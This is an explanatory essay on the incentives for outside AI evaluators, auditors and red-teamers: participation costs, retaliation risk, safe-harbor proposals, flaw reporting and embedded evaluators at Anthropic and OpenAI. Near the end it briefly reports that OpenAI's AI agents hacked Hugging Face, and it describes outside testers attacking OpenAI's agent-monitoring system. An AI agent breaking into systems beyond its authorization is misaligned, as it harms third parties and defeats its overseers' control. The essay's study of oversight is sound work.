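# Why outside auditors and reviewers do or do not take part in AI oversight when it is costly

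## What an outside overseer weighs before taking part

Companies that develop artificial intelligence test their own systems, and mostly decide for themselves what to test and publish. An outside overseer is any person or body, not employed by the developer, that examines an AI system or the developer's practices. An overseer might test a model for dangerous abilities, check a hiring program for bias, or report that a chatbot gave harmful advice.

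A government can order a company to undergo an audit, but someone still has to agree to do it. Where no law requires an audit, outside oversight depends on people who come forward or accept an invitation. Many decline because the work takes time, often pays little, and can get them sued or their accounts closed.

### The overseers and their costs

The work ranges from months inside a company to a few clicks on a form.

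- An evaluator tests what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its developer manages the risks. In 2025, for example, staff of Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote test tasks on fraud and phishing for an international exercise.
- An embedded evaluator does such work inside the developer, with access close to an employee's: say, a specialist who spends two months in the company's offices reading its internal safety records.
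- An auditor checks a system or a company against a stated standard and reports a conclusion, as when an accounting firm examines whether a recruitment program treats men and women alike.
- An independent researcher may be a doctoral student who looks for ways around a public chatbot's safety rules, without having asked the company.
- A bounty hunter finds a flaw and reports it for an advertised reward.
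- An ordinary user notices that a translation app turns every nurse into a woman, and complains.
- A data donor gives an auditor her age and ethnicity so that the auditor can check a hiring program for discrimination.
- A journalist interviews former employees and publishes what they describe.
- A peer reviewer reads a scientific paper before publication, usually unpaid. Reviewers judge papers rather than AI systems, but they belong here because experimenters have tried payment and anonymity on them.

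All outside overseers spend time on the work, and embedded evaluators spend a good deal of it before they see anything sensitive. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) mentions vetting, company-managed devices, supervised workspaces and escorts, which also take up the time of the developer's engineers, lawyers and managers. A shorter visit or a smaller team would reduce this burden, but the evaluators would find less.

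Outside evaluators spend money on computing power, test data and access to the model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that whoever supplies these resources tends to keep some control over the result. African teams that designed the tests but did not control the resources had at most partial independence. The paper treats a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource for as long as it lasts, but free credits from a provider as only partly the evaluator's, because the provider can withdraw them.

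An auditor who declares the AI in a self-driving car safe could be held responsible if the car then crashes. Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023) warn in *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* that if this responsibility is too heavy, "very few would be willing to conduct the audits", and they suggest exemptions or insurance. They add that fees may not match the responsibility, so demand for AI audits could grow without drawing in more auditors. Their argument is based on a study group's discussions and expert interviews, and they did not count refusals. Independent researchers face a different legal risk, because developers can use their terms of service to close a tester's account or even sue, as *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) explains.

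Taking part can also make an overseer less independent, a loss that is harder to measure. An evaluator needs the developer's goodwill to test its future models, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes an implicit pressure to avoid findings that could endanger later access. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) says that researchers who collect data through a company's official interface may be less willing to publish because they fear losing access to it. Payment creates a similar dependence. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses the term "evaluator capture" for the risk that an evaluator that depends on fees from the companies it tests will stop being an informative check on them, and compares such evaluators with the credit-rating agencies that issuers of securities paid before the 2008 crisis. An overseer can guard against this by insisting on editorial independence,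 the right to decide its own findings and publish them without the developer's approval, but the developer can refuse.

Loss of privacy affects data donors most, though embedded evaluators also give up some when they are vetted. Overseers may also face retaliation, meaning a loss that someone imposes on them for taking part, such as a lawsuit, a closed account, lost access or lost work. Unlike the other burdens, retaliation is uncertain. Most overseers will never suffer it, but all of them have to guess how likely it is.

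### The participation condition

A person takes part if doing so is worth at least as much as the best alternative, once all costs and risks are counted in. As a formula:

V + R + pB − C − qL ≥ U

V is the personal and reputational value of the work, including the satisfaction of having done it. R is the payment. B is how much the person values the change the work might bring about, and p is the chance that it does. C is the direct costs, such as time and equipment, q is the chance of retaliation, and L is the loss from it. U is what the person would get from the best alternative, which may be doing nothing.

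In a hypothetical example, someone asks a researcher to audit a hiring program. The values, in arbitrary units, are V = 1, R = 2, p = 0.1, B = 20, C = 4, q = 0.2, L = 10 and U = 0.

| Situation | V | R | pB | C | qL | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | −1 | declines |
| Retaliation less likely (q = 0.05) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 | joins |
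| Anonymity achieves that cut but removes V | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | declines |

With her name on the report, she joins as long as the chance of retaliation is 10% or less. Without it, even perfect protection (q = 0) only brings the sum to zero, where she is indifferent. So anonymity can fail to recruit people even when it fully protects them. In the anonymous version, raising the fee to R = 2.5 would be just enough to bring the sum to zero. Another option is to leave q at 0.2 and make her findings more likely to matter, for instance through a promise that a regulator will act on them. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.15 also brings the sum to zero.

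The formula treats a 5% chance of losing 10 as equal to a certain loss of 0.5, but someone who could lose a house would probably give the risk more weight. It also treats the terms as independent, though changing one can change others. A fee from the developer raises R, but it also lowers V and p if readers then trust the audit less.

*Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) reports a laboratory experiment that isolates fairly well how much V is worth to real people. The experimenters formed groups of two to eight and gave everyone $10 except one unlucky member. Any of the others could offer to give up $1 in some sessions, or $4 in others, so that the unlucky member would end up with as much as the giver. Only the first volunteer paid. In half of the treatments, the experimenters announced beforehand that they would tell everyone in the room which volunteers had paid. When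 helping cost $1, this recognition raised the estimated share of people who volunteered at the first possible instant from 22% to 36%. At $4, the share rose from 15% to 19%, a difference too small to be conclusive on its own.

When helping cost more, the share of people who would not help even when nobody else could rose from 21% to 40% without recognition, and from 17% to 42% with it. Recognition seems to encourage people to help when helping is cheap, and to do much less when it is expensive. The stakes were a few dollars and nobody risked retaliation, so these percentages are not estimates for auditing. The result is still a reason not to assume that credit alone will make up for a heavy workload.

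Few studies have directly measured working AI auditors' willingness to take part by offering them different terms and recording which ones they accept. The closest is *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026), an experiment in which data donors chose between hypothetical designs for donating data to a fairness audit. The best evidence on people who face professional risks comes from computer security, a neighboring field.

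*The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) draws on interviews with dozens of American and British computer science researchers. Some had abandoned projects or avoided whole areas because of legal risk. Others had found security flaws but not disclosed them. Those who carried on most often described their work as a public service, which corresponds to a large B or V in the formula. The study is qualitative, so it shows that these things happen but not how often.

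*Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026) reports an online survey of 112 security researchers and journalists. Fear of threats had affected the work of 44%. Yet among those who had received a legal threat, 63% did not retract or change anything. I would not read the second figure as proof that threats do little, because respondents chose to take part, and people whom threats had driven out of the field were less likely to be among them. Doe and Whittaker suspect that some researchers could not judge their legal risk and worried more as a result. If so, q in the formula is a belief, and good legal advice could change it without any change in the law.

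### When one auditor would be enough

So far the overseer has decided alone, but often several people could do the same job, and each would be happy for another to do it. Bergstrom and his co-authors give the example of a broken traffic signal on a busy street. Every driver wants somebody to phone the authorities, and every driver can assume that somebody else has. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this situation as a game in which one person's costly act benefits everyone.

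Suppose that n auditors can each audit a popular AI product. A finished audit is worth b to each of them, and doing one costs the auditor c, which is less than b. They decide at the same time, without talking to each other, and each stays out with probability s.

An auditor who acts gets b − c for certain. One who stays out gets b unless the other n − 1 all stay out too, which comes to b(1 − sⁿ⁻¹) on average. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, everyone randomizes with the same odds and nobody can gain by changing them, so the two amounts must be equal. That gives sⁿ⁻¹ = c/b, and therefore s = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)), the solution that Diekmann (1993) states in different letters. The audit fails to happen when all n stay out, which has probability

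sⁿ = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

If the cost is a fifth of the benefit (c/b = 0.2), each of two auditors acts 80% of the time, and the chance that nobody acts is 4%. With ten auditors, each acts only about 16% of the time, and the chance that nobody acts rises to about 17%. That chance approaches 20% as the group grows further.

The participation condition shows why having more candidates can lead to a worse result. An auditor's work changes the outcome only if nobody else would have done it, so p is the chance that all the others stay out. If ten auditors were each as likely to take part as each of the two, p would be about one in two million, and none would have a reason to take part. Each therefore becomes less likely to take part, until p is high enough to justify the cost.

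The game has other equilibria in which exactly one auditor acts and the rest stay out. Diekmann notes that players usually cannot reach these without coordination. This is a fairly strong argument for appointing a particular auditor, or at least letting candidates talk to each other, rather than appealing to the research community in general.

People in laboratory experiments behave only partly as the theory predicts. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found that individuals did volunteer less in larger groups. But groups in which nobody volunteered became rarer as group size increased, although in equilibrium they should become more common. Adding some randomness to people's choices in the model can explain this. Participants also differed a lot in their readiness to volunteer.

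Those differences may matter more than the equilibrium does. In the experiment with the $10 bonus, the share of people who volunteered at the first instant did not detectably depend on group size. The lowest share was 15%, for the costly deed without recognition. At that rate, if candidates are independent, a group of seven contains at least one such person 68% of the time, and a group of thirty more than 99% of the time. Bergstrom and colleagues conclude that eager volunteers solve the problem unless the task needs widespread participation. One eager volunteer may be enough to report a flaw in a chatbot, but the keenest 15% are little help to a fairness audit that needs thousands of data donors.

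### How many take part, who they are, and how hard they work

One change in terms can push these three outcomes in different directions. If a developer doubles its fee for outside evaluations but also demands approval of anything the evaluators publish, more firms may apply, but the ones that cared most about publishing will leave. This is a selection effect, a change in who takes part rather than in how many do. Some of those who sign up for the money may also shirk, or put in little real effort, a problem that journal editors know from peer review. The developer could then truthfully announce that it has more outside evaluators while learning less from them.

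What an appeal emphasizes can also affect who volunteers. In the $10 experiment, subjects who had joined a bone marrow registry were about 14 percentage points more likely than others to volunteer at the first instant, though there were only 23 of them. Past blood donors were no quicker than others, but they were 10 points more likely to volunteer at the last possible moment. An invitation to be the one who makes the difference may attract people like the registry members, while a warning that nobody else has come forward may attract people like the blood donors.

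Headcounts also don't show differences in what participants did, as the Kenyan case illustrates. The institute's staff wrote tasks, translated test data into Kiswahili and are listed as co-authors of the report. But Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any of the models, and Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing and analysis.

Fear may also change what overseers do without changing how many take part. Threatpost's *Bug Hunters Prefer Communication Over Compensation* covers a survey by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration in which six in ten security researchers worried that reporting a flaw privately would bring legal trouble. The agency concluded that this fear was not a barrier in itself, but that it might lead researchers to disclose flaws differently. Counting only active researchers would not reveal this effect.

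### Anonymity, confidentiality and pseudonymity

People use "anonymous" for three arrangements that protect an overseer to different degrees. Under anonymity, no one who could reward or punish the overseer can learn who they are. Under confidentiality, an intermediary knows who the overseer is and promises not to tell. Under a pseudonym, the overseer uses a lasting name other than their own and can build a reputation under it. For example, "Dissent Doe" is the pseudonym of a co-author of the survey on threats.

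Much of what researchers call anonymity is confidentiality. Pisaniello, Park and Thomas describe their interviewees as anonymous, but the interviewers spoke with them. The interviewers protect them by leaving out identifying context and not linking one person's quotations together. In the experiment with the $10 bonus, "full anonymity" meant that the other players could not see who had volunteered, but the experimenters recorded every choice.

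The distinction matters because an intermediary can be pressured to reveal who the overseer is. Of the people in Doe and Whittaker's survey who reported legal threats against themselves or their employer, 17% had received a subpoena or a demand for information. One said that their news outlet retracted a story to avoid having to reveal a source in court. Confidentiality therefore lowers q only to the extent that the intermediary is willing and legally able to keep the secret. But confidentiality also lets the intermediary pay the overseer and vouch for their skill, which is hard to do for someone nobody can identify.

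A pseudonym keeps part of V, because credit goes to the name and the person can use it again. If it saved half of V for the invented researcher and cut q to 0.05, her sum would be zero, compared with −0.5 under full anonymity. But each new publication under the same name gives an opponent more material for working out who is behind it.

Most security researchers seem to prefer credit to anonymity, since 74% of those in the survey put their names on their published reports. Some respondents who had never received a threat attributed this to staying anonymous or to publishing under their organization's name. Some overseers cannot choose to be anonymous. A developer that vets an embedded evaluator and issues her a laptop knows who she is, and the non-disclosure agreement she may have to sign protects the company's information but does not hide her identity.

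## Independent researchers and the proposal for a safe harbor

An independent researcher who tests a chatbot without an invitation or a testing contract still needs an account, often linked to a credit card, and must accept the developer's terms of service to open one. The developer can see which account sends strange requests and can close it.

### How terms of service deter testing

A usage policy lists what people may not do with an AI system, and the terms of service make that list binding. Safety researchers break these rules as a normal part of their work. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether a cleverly worded request will make a model write hate speech has to try it.

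In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and 22 co-authors reviewed the policies of seven AI companies in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney all prohibited much of this work, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules.

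The co-authors knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended during public interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often. The paper withholds most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so nobody else can count the cases or check what the researchers had done.

The paper describes one case, that of the artist Reid Southen, one of its co-authors. He and Gary Marcus had published evidence that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. The company gives no refunds, so such suspensions soon cost hundreds of dollars. It also blocks credit cards and email addresses, which makes it hard to open a new account. Its terms warn users that if they knowingly infringe copyright and this costs the company money, "we're going to come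 find You and collect that money from You".

Losing an account probably harms researchers more than losing the money, because they use the same accounts for their other work and a ban over one test can halt several projects. Suspended researchers also had few ways to object. In early 2024 the co-authors found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven companies, and only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcing the rules against them.

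Most of the paper's examples of lawsuits come from outside AI safety research. Two American laws worry researchers most. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorization or beyond what it has authorized, and companies have used it against security researchers. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets a company sue someone who gets around a technical lock on copyrighted material. In February 2024 OpenAI, defending itself against a copyright suit by the *New York Times*, argued that the newspaper's probing of its model had been hacking. OpenAI made this argument in a commercial dispute, but a researcher who uses similar methods could reasonably take note of it.

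### The two safe harbors

A safe harbor is a developer's promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for testing a system in good faith and within stated rules. Longpre and his co-authors propose separate promises for lawsuits and accounts, because a developer that agrees not to sue can still lock a researcher out.

Under the legal safe harbor, the developer would promise not to threaten or sue anyone who follows its vulnerability disclosure policy, the published rules for people who look for flaws. It would treat their research as authorized under the computer fraud law, make no claim under Section 1201 and waive any of its terms that conflict with the research. If somebody else sued a researcher, the developer would make it known that the researcher acted in good faith. In return, researchers would test only the systems the policy covers, avoid harming users and leave other people's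 data alone. They would also report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

The technical safe harbor covers account suspensions. The developer makes "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts that researchers use in good faith, and promises not to limit research merely because the results could hurt the company. It can keep this promise by reviewing researchers in advance or suspensions afterwards.

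Under the proposal's advance review, universities, nonprofits or public bodies would approve researchers and give them access keys. Each organization would answer for any misuse of its keys. The University of Michigan already played a similar role for researchers who studied Meta's social media data. Advance review lets researchers work without interruption, but a developer could choose only a few friendly organizations and exclude its critics. Under review afterwards, a researcher whose account was suspended could appeal through a transparent process and regain access if the research turned out to be legitimate. Companies would find this easier to accept, but the researcher cannot work during the appeal.

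Under the participation condition, a researcher may need both promises. The invented researcher in the earlier example had an expected loss from retaliation of 2 and a sum of −1. Suppose half of that loss came from a 1% chance of losing 100 in a lawsuit, and the other half from a 20% chance of losing 5 through a suspension. A legal safe harbor that she fully trusted would raise her sum only to zero. Adding a technical safe harbor would raise it to +1, and she would go ahead.

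A company cannot promise researchers immunity from criminal prosecution. Generating certain images is a crime in some places, whatever the reason, and the co-authors say governments would have to protect researchers who test for such content.

### Who decides what counts as good faith

Some companies already had safe harbors in 2024, but these mostly covered traditional security flaws such as unauthorized access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. This clause removes much of the safe harbor's value, because a company is most tempted to sue over findings that embarrass it and would also be tempted to see bad faith in those cases.

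Longpre and his co-authors say the most important condition of a legal safe harbor is removing this discretion. They would judge good faith by comparing what the researcher did with the published rules, and the researcher would have to be able to justify her conduct in court. In 2022, the US Department of Justice defined good-faith security research as testing solely to find or fix a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to improve security. Longpre and his co-authors adopt this definition and extend it from security flaws to any behavior that a developer's usage policy prohibits.

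Developers worry that people who misuse models would claim the same protection. A criminal who asks a model for help with malware could say he is only testing it. The co-authors reply that this claim would not protect him, because protection depends on conduct, and anyone who breaks the law or the disclosure rules loses it. They add that rules which discourage only honest people make it harder for those people to study the weaknesses that criminals exploit.

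The reply is convincing for lawsuits, because by then both sides can examine what the person did, but it is weaker for suspensions. A company suspends an account to stop harm that may be under way, and at that moment a careful researcher's requests can look just like a criminal's. The co-authors acknowledge that the difficulty is telling the two apart without much burden on the developer, though they think it is manageable. In practice, their technical safe harbor offers researchers a fair hearing, but a company could still close an account by mistake.

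### What has changed since 2024

Also in March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for such a safe harbor. Leading AI companies had promised at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. According to a June 2024 memo for the Federation of American Scientists, few of the companies had kept that promise.

After seeing an early draft of the safe harbor paper, OpenAI extended its own safe harbor to "academic model safety research", although the co-authors still found it unclear which activities this covered.

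*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief by six of the co-authors from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reported in February 2025 that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. The brief draws on the same review of seven companies, so it is better evidence about 2024 than about the terms in late 2026. A safe harbor policy that IBM (2025) issued the same month as the brief covers people who test for "a security flaw or vulnerability". Someone who showed that a model gives worse medical advice to women could not be sure this wording protected her.

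**Coordinated flaw disclosure.** Researchers who are promised protection may still not know whom to tell about a flaw. At an October 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said that ordinary software testing has set rules for disclosure, whereas in AI he simply writes a paper and posts it online. Companies that have built a flawed model into their products also need to know about the flaw.

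*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, March 2025) presents a proposal by 34 authors for reporting flaws in AI systems. A researcher would fill out a standard report that identifies the system, describes the flaw and explains how to reproduce it. If the flaw is a bad output, the report would also state how often it appears. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would send the report to every affected company and, after a delay, to the public. Researchers could submit reports anonymously and still answer the developer's questions, which an ordinary company email address does not allow.

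Under the proposal, a company should not take legal action against a researcher without evidence that she broke its rules, so she would not have to prove her good intentions first.

On July 1, 2026, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released a demonstration version of part of this system, a free tool called FLARE-AI that prepares one report for many recipients. They estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) that a researcher who wanted to warn a dozen organizations could otherwise spend a day or more on forms. FLARE-AI requires only six answers, with up to 30 fields for those who want to say more. It saves researchers some writing, but so far it delivers reports to only a few organizations that have agreed to receive them, so a report may not reach everyone it should. It reduces direct costs (C in the formula) but not the risk of retaliation.

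**HackerOne's safe harbor.** HackerOne, which runs programs through which businesses pay outside hackers for finding flaws, helped write the 2025 proposal. On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced a standard safe harbor for AI research that its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it promises not to sue over good-faith AI research, grants limited exemptions from its terms of service, and supports the researcher if a third party makes a claim over authorized work. The announcement does not include a promise to keep researchers' accounts open.

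HackerOne's guide for customers follows the 2024 proposal on judging whether a researcher acted in good faith. A company may not decide this alone or withdraw protection retroactively. If the company and the researcher disagree, they are to refer to best practices, but the guide names no one to settle the dispute.

New HackerOne programs get its older safe harbor for security research automatically, but companies must opt in to the AI version. Opting in does not change which systems researchers may test, so a company could display the badge while leaving its main model out of the program. HackerOne names Anthropic and several other customers in its announcement but does not say whether any of them has adopted the AI version.

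In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer seek criminal charges under the computer fraud law for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop's report on HackerOne's safe harbor. The policy does not stop companies from suing, and it does not cover research outside security, such as work on bias. Cohen and Sherrets write in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that their company has urged the department to protect AI research too, and has supported a copyright exemption for it. HackerOne's guide, which describes the position as of January 1, 2026, still lists the exemption as a recommendation. Most of the change since 2024 has therefore come from voluntary promises and better forms, and a researcher's protection still depends largely on which company's model she tests.

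### What evaluators say stops them

In the largest survey of auditors, *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022), auditors named companies' unwillingness to undergo an audit and the cost of auditing, rather than legal risk, as the two biggest barriers. The study identified 438 people and 189 organizations with a connection to AI auditing, and drew on 152 survey responses and interviews with ten leading figures. Several interviewees said companies were unwilling because they had legal fears of their own. Once a company has looked for discrimination and found it, it can no longer claim that it did not know.

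This ranking is weak evidence about people who test without an invitation, since they do not need the company to agree. Only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit, and only 11 identified themselves as third-party auditors, who have no contract with the company. Only one interviewee was a third-party auditor, a journalist who scraped data from websites and said the biggest barrier was "probably legal". A federal court had ruled in 2020 that research into algorithmic discrimination does not violate the computer fraud law, but other courts disagreed. The journalist kept auditing, but said the legal threat "constantly hangs as a specter over the work we do".

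Another reason to stay away is that the company may not act on the findings. In the survey, 80% of the auditors had recommended changes that the company then did not make, and 28 of 43 said they lacked a commitment from the company to fix problems by a set time. In the formula, this means a low p, the chance that the work changes anything. A safe harbor does not raise p, but a reporting system might, by getting the finding to someone willing to act.

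In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) also asked about motives and barriers, but among developers. In September 2025 they held ten interviews, each lasting 45 to 90 minutes, with people from for-profit and nonprofit organizations that build models. One interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Others mentioned a shortage of staff, a lack of good methods and the time needed to design new ones. One said that their company played down bias because of the political climate. Outside evaluators may well face the same shortage of staff and methods, but these interviews cannot confirm it.

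Reuel and colleagues scored 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from third parties. They rated the reporting on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact, from 0 (not reported) to 3 (reported in detail). Third-party evaluations averaged 2.64 and developers' release reports 0.77. The method probably explains part of the gap, because the team searched for published outside evaluations, while a developer's report scored 0 on every subject it left out.

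Even so, outsiders had written a good deal about bias and harmful content but almost nothing about the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. Developers rarely publish that information, and nobody can find it by questioning a chatbot. A safe harbor would not help, because these evaluators need companies to disclose the information.

### Researchers in poorer countries

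A promise not to close researchers' accounts helps less if they cannot afford to use them. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have adequate computing power. Several of the twelve African projects they studied relied on free credits. The African research community Masakhane designed Uhura, a test for African languages, and ran it on models from OpenAI and Anthropic with free credits from OpenAI. The team behind IrokoBench, another language test, had to combine credits from five providers, each with its own application and time limit.

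A company that gives credits can retaliate without suing or suspending anyone, by not renewing the credits. The safe harbor proposal would do little to prevent this, because it is hard to show that a company ended a gift as a penalty. Adan and colleagues therefore ask for renewable access over several years. They also count an evaluator as independent only if it can run hostile tests without risking its access.

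Two of the twelve projects were rated as highly independent, and neither needed a large budget. Sunbird AI in Uganda used about 20 hours of processor time for one study, which a foundation grant paid for. The South African project SAfriSenti had no outside funding and used university hardware, some paid cloud services and volunteers who labeled the data. Relying on volunteers limited how much it could do.

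Besides money, it seems to matter a great deal who sets up a project and assigns the roles. A Spanish-led study of fetal ultrasound ran on a single consumer graphics card, but the African hospitals that supplied scans neither designed the study nor did the analysis. Like Kenya, Canada has no record of running models in the international joint tests, although it is a rich country.

The study does not examine legal protection, so it cannot show how much the threat of a lawsuit adds to these difficulties. It also covers only projects that produced enough documentation to analyze, so it misses anyone who gave up early. The template promises in the safe harbor paper refer to American laws, and a researcher in Nairobi would need to know whether they also protected her from a claim in Kenya.

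### Whether fear has reduced the amount of research

Many researchers, including some in Pisaniello, Park and Thomas's interviews and in Doe and Whittaker's survey, report that fear has changed their work, but none of the evidence here measures how much research is missing as a result. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* cites a 2023 Ars Technica headline reporting that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying the social network X because they feared that Elon Musk might sue. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Longpre added that some people may worry about their chances of a job at the companies they test.

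These accounts are credible, but someone else may take up a project that one person drops, so a count of dropped projects would not measure the loss to the field.

The 2024 paper draws its evidence from informal discussions among its co-authors and their colleagues. The co-authors note that this sample leaves out anyone whom legal uncertainty had deterred from safety research altogether, which would make the problem look smaller than it is. But they were also arguing for a safe harbor, and the only case they describe in detail happened to one of them. At the October 2024 workshop, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, which works for legal protection of such research, said that real-life examples of deterred research would be very helpful. This suggests that even supporters had few examples.

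Fear of having their accounts suspended may influence which models independent researchers study. According to the co-authors, these researchers concentrated on Meta's Llama models and on OpenAI's. Anyone can download Llama and test it on their own computer, without an account that could be suspended. But a downloaded model also allows deeper tests, which is a good reason to prefer it even for researchers who don't fear suspension. OpenAI's models were popular even though they required an account and the company had suspended researchers. The co-authors were also relying on their own experience, not a count of studies.

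Fear may change what people study more than how much they study. In the same discussions, researchers described choosing milder attacks over more dangerous ones, and text over images, because they were unsure how companies would react. Some shared sensitive findings only with close contacts. The number of published papers could then stay the same or grow while the most serious flaws got less attention. The paper cites a long list of published jailbreaks and other attacks, so plenty of forbidden work was still published.

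Researchers could measure more directly how safe harbors affect the amount of testing. OpenAI had widened its safe harbor by March 2024, while Meta's still covered only security. A researcher could count adversarial tests of each company's models before and after the change, adjusting for the models' popularity. HackerOne could compare the number and seriousness of AI flaw reports in each program before and after a company adopts HackerOne's AI safe harbor. This would be more informative than comparing different programs, because companies that opt in may already treat researchers better than others do. HackerOne says that adoption leads to better testing, but its announcement gives no figures.

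## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

A safe harbor helps researchers who test a model without the developer's permission. Embedded evaluators need an invitation, and the developer can attach terms to it, such as a right to remove material from their report before anyone else reads it. Anthropic and OpenAI both negotiated such terms in the autumn of 2026. Enough of the negotiations became public to compare what evaluators wanted with what they got.

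### From short visits to public promises

The main evaluator in this case is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI. It had previously worked with the companies for shorter periods. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning.

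OpenAI gave outsiders more access that summer, but on stricter terms. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to attack the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system*, OpenAI had both researchers accompanied on site and gave them devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

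METR and Redwood also investigated how OpenAI's agents came to hack the software company Hugging Face. The incident put pressure on the whole industry. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed evaluators in his company and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said on September 12 that his company would do the same, and OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence". Late that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that includes independent evaluation but does not specify how to conduct it.

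In private, the companies asked for more control than these promises suggest. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters, in a story carried by The Indian Express, that as recently as October 5 both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by October 8.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. The summer pilot had not let METR and Redwood disclose this.

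### Anthropic's three tiers

On October 15 Anthropic announced its agreement with METR. The company explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows this material to evaluators, who tell the public what they conclude from it.

Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The six cannot see customer data, legally privileged information such as lawyers' advice, or the architecture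 of Anthropic's models.

METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing:

- In the first tier, evaluators conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, which they may challenge in public.
- In the third, they have access close to an employee's, with publication rights similar to those in the second tier.

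Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions within narrowly defined categories. If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it can say so publicly and describe what kind of information is missing, as long as it does not reveal the information itself. METR has already assessed redactions in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), for which it compared the public version of an Anthropic report with the original. It judged the redactions on four criteria, including how much Anthropic had removed and whether METR's reviewers agreed with the stated reasons.

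An evaluator who objects publicly warns readers to be careful and may embarrass the company, but the objection does not restore the missing text. Objecting works best when the evaluator has a good reputation, because readers have to decide whom to believe without seeing the evidence.

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, told French readers that Anthropic would not be able to silence the evaluators, which fairly describes METR's terms but not SecureBio's. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic must approve what SecureBio publishes, and says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. This is an awkward position for a critic, even if nobody at Anthropic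 applies pressure, because SecureBio is judging the work of the company that will decide whether to expand its access and rights.

### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic's announcement says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. The three evaluators Anthropic has named meet this standard to different degrees.

METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, but companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access to models and free tokens (the units in which developers meter use of a model). It can work without fees because it raises money elsewhere. METR's *Updates* reports commitments of around $71 million in the six months before August 14, 2026, and support in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which brings together philanthropic donors. METR still depends somewhat on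 the companies for free tokens, just as the African teams depended on donated credits to run their tests.

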